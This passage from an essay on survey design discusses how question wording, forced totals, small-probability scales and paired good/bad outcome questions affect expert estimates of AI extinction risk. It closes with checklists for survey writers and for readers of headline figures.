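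People may find permanent flourishing on that scale too far-fetched to take seriously, so it would be worth also testing a more believable outcome, such as AI making most people much richer and healthier. AI Impacts had volunteers say aloud what they thought each question meant as they took a trial version of its survey, and the same method could show what people imagine when they read "flourishing". Pew Research Center calls this kind of pretesting essential, especially for new questions.

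### Totals and tiny probabilities

Requiring answers to add up to 100% prevents one kind of inconsistency, but it also hides whether people would have been inconsistent without the rule. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend checking whether a person's forecasts are logically consistent, particularly for extreme events, where accuracy is hard to check. If someone would have answered 60% for flourishing and 60% for extinction, researchers could learn something important from those answers about how firmly the person holds either view, but a forced total would prevent them from seeing those answers. A reasonable compromise is to ask the questions separately, then show people their total if it exceeds 100% and let them revise. Researchers should keep both sets of answers and use the first for the experiment.

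Very small probabilities are harder to ask about fairly. Karger and colleagues point out that people tend to overweight a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it, and otherwise ignore it. Asking about extinction at all may therefore inflate the answer, and adding a good outcome wouldn't necessarily fix that. But the "1 in X" experiment shows that trying to correct for this with a list of rare events may push answers down just as artificially.

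The most promising method comes from research on swine flu. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, asked people to mark their chances of catching the disease, and of dying if they caught it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Only those who answered between 0% and 1% got a follow-up question with finer options in that range. Fewer people then answered 0%, and the revised answers better predicted people's attitudes and reported behavior regarding the disease.

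This method suits a survey about extinction because someone who believes the chance is 5% never sees an option such as "1 in 100,000" and so can't be influenced by it. But the method can't help people who write 5% loosely to mean "very unlikely", because they never reach the follow-up either.

Another option is a "magnifier scale", which enlarges the part between 0% and 1% for everyone. Its designers meant it to reduce exaggerated perceptions of unlikely health problems, according to *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005). A scale built to lower answers is hardly neutral when people disagree about the size of the risk. Kauk used a less intrusive method, telling the models to use as many decimal places as they needed. This allows tiny answers without giving an example of one, but Kauk did not test how it affected the answers.

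Respondents can also reach a small number in steps. Someone might give a 20% chance that humans lose control of an advanced system, a 10% chance that they fail to regain it and a 10% chance that this leads to extinction. The result is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2%,

or 1 in 500, although none of the three answers was below 10%. Karger and colleagues recommend tree diagrams of this kind, partly because they show what the final probability depends on. The steps take time, and choosing them is another decision that can affect the answer. A tree with only one path to disaster also leaves out all the others.

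### Asking about risk alone, or about both sides

A question that asks only about bad outcomes makes sense when a decision depends only on the risk. Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that would reduce the chance of extinction without delaying any benefits. It needs to know the size of the risk and how much the rule would reduce it, but not the chance of flourishing.

But the government still needs an accurate estimate of the risk. Karger and colleagues suggest judging policies by the absolute reduction in risk, since halving a 1-in-1,000 risk is worth more than halving a 1-in-100,000 risk. If the rule would halve the risk, the reduction is 8.1 percentage points using the mean from the 2023 extinction-only question, and 4.5 points using the mean for "extremely bad" on the list. The question format could therefore affect whether the rule seems worth its cost, even to people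 who care only about risk.

Karger and colleagues argue convincingly that forecasters should give policy-makers unbiased estimates and let them weigh the stakes afterwards, even if underestimating the risk of extinction is worse than overestimating it. Otherwise, a forecaster and a policy-maker may each add a safety margin without knowing about the other's. The same reasoning counts against defending a survey question that produces high answers as the cautious choice.

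Keeping a question that asks only about bad outcomes also allows comparisons over time. AI Impacts has used the same wording since 2022, and replacing it would break the series. A survey can preserve the series by giving a random half of respondents the old question and the other half the new one.

Paired questions are better for decisions about whether to speed up, slow down or stop AI development, because those decisions affect both the benefits and the risks. They also make the results harder to misread. In 2023, many researchers gave substantial probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues found that 64% gave both a probability above zero, and that 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good still gave "extremely good" at least 5%. An article that reports only the extinction figure makes these researchers look purely pessimistic.

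AAPOR's advice favours pairing, but not clearly. AAPOR defines a balanced question as one that represents both sides of an issue equally, and it counts "support or oppose" or the words "or not" as enough. By that standard, a question that lets people answer anything from 0% to 100% is arguably balanced without a paired question. AAPOR also warns against giving information about only one side, such as asking whether to build a television transmitter and mentioning only the educational benefits. A survey that summarises an argument for the dangers of AI before asking about extinction is closer to that example than a survey that asks the same question without the summary.

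Extra time is a weak objection to adding one question. The AI Impacts survey takes about a quarter of an hour, and typing one more percentage should take less than half a minute. Longer formats can be a serious burden. Rethink Priorities left an open question about the causes of extinction out of a large American survey because written answers would have taken too much time and money. A five-outcome list falls in between, since people have to think of five numbers and make them add up to 100%.

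In the discussion under *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025), Connacher Murphy argued that no single forecasting question can satisfy every reasonable demand, and that a survey should be a portfolio of different questions. Bouchard, on the other side of the dispute, made the related point that a survey needs at least two versions of a question to measure how much the wording biased the answers. Randomly assigning the versions takes little extra effort, because each person still answers only one.

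The researchers should then publish the range, for example "between 9% and 16% on average, depending on the question". This keeps them, and the journalists who read their summary, from reporting only the most striking number. The range isn't a margin of error, because every version of the question could be biased in the same direction.

### Averaging over different lists

It is tempting to average the versions into a single figure. When AI Impacts asked about dates in two ways, it didn't know which was more accurate, so it gave them equal weight. The same approach to the 2023 risk questions would give

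(16.2% + 9%) / 2 = 12.6%.

Averaging removes a bias only if the versions err in opposite directions by similar amounts. Here the average is too high under either theory. It is more than twice the 5.5% implied by the equal-split model and above the 9% that is the better estimate under support theory. An average does depend less on one arbitrary choice of categories, but readers should be able to see the figures that went into it.

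*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* notes that analysts have considerable freedom in how they divide up the possible outcomes. One response is to give some of that freedom to the experts. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* points out that experts often think about the same problem in quite different ways, and that making them all use the same categories could make their answers less informative. It presents a method for combining probabilities from experts whose categories differ. An AI researcher who worries about loss of control could then divide the future according to who is in charge, while a colleague who worries about engineered viruses could divide it according to who has access to the technology. This would suit long interviews with twenty experts better than an online survey of two thousand.

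Asking for a range instead of a single number is more practical. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability. The suggested categories still influenced their answers, but when those categories conflicted with the correct ones, some people widened their range to cover both. In the six-group experiment, everyone could give a lowest and highest plausible figure after the main questions. If the bad-only group typically answered 15% and the good-first group 9%, and both gave ranges of about 2% to 30%, the format would have changed which number people picked from a vague belief, but probably not the belief itself.

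### Checklists

For survey writers:

- Decide which decision the answer should inform, and ask about both good and bad outcomes unless only the risk matters.
- Describe the bad outcome in the same words in every version, and state whether respondents should assume that HLMI exists.
- Choose a good outcome of similar scale and duration, and check in a pretest that people find it believable.
- Randomly assign at least two formats, and put them before any questions about harms.
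- Allow decimals, and offer finer options only to people who have already answered 1% or less.
- Choose the main comparison and the group sizes before collecting data.
- Publish the results for every version, with the full distribution and the anonymised answers.

For readers of a headline figure:

- Find the exact question. Does it name any good outcomes, and how many categories does it have?
- Check whether the figure is a mean, a median or the share of people above a threshold.
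- Look for a deadline and for assumptions, such as that HLMI exists or that nobody restrains AI companies.
- See what respondents read or answered just before the question.
- Look for other versions of the question in the same survey, and compare their results.
- Before treating a change between two surveys as a change of opinion, check that the wording, the answer format and the kind of people surveyed stayed the same.
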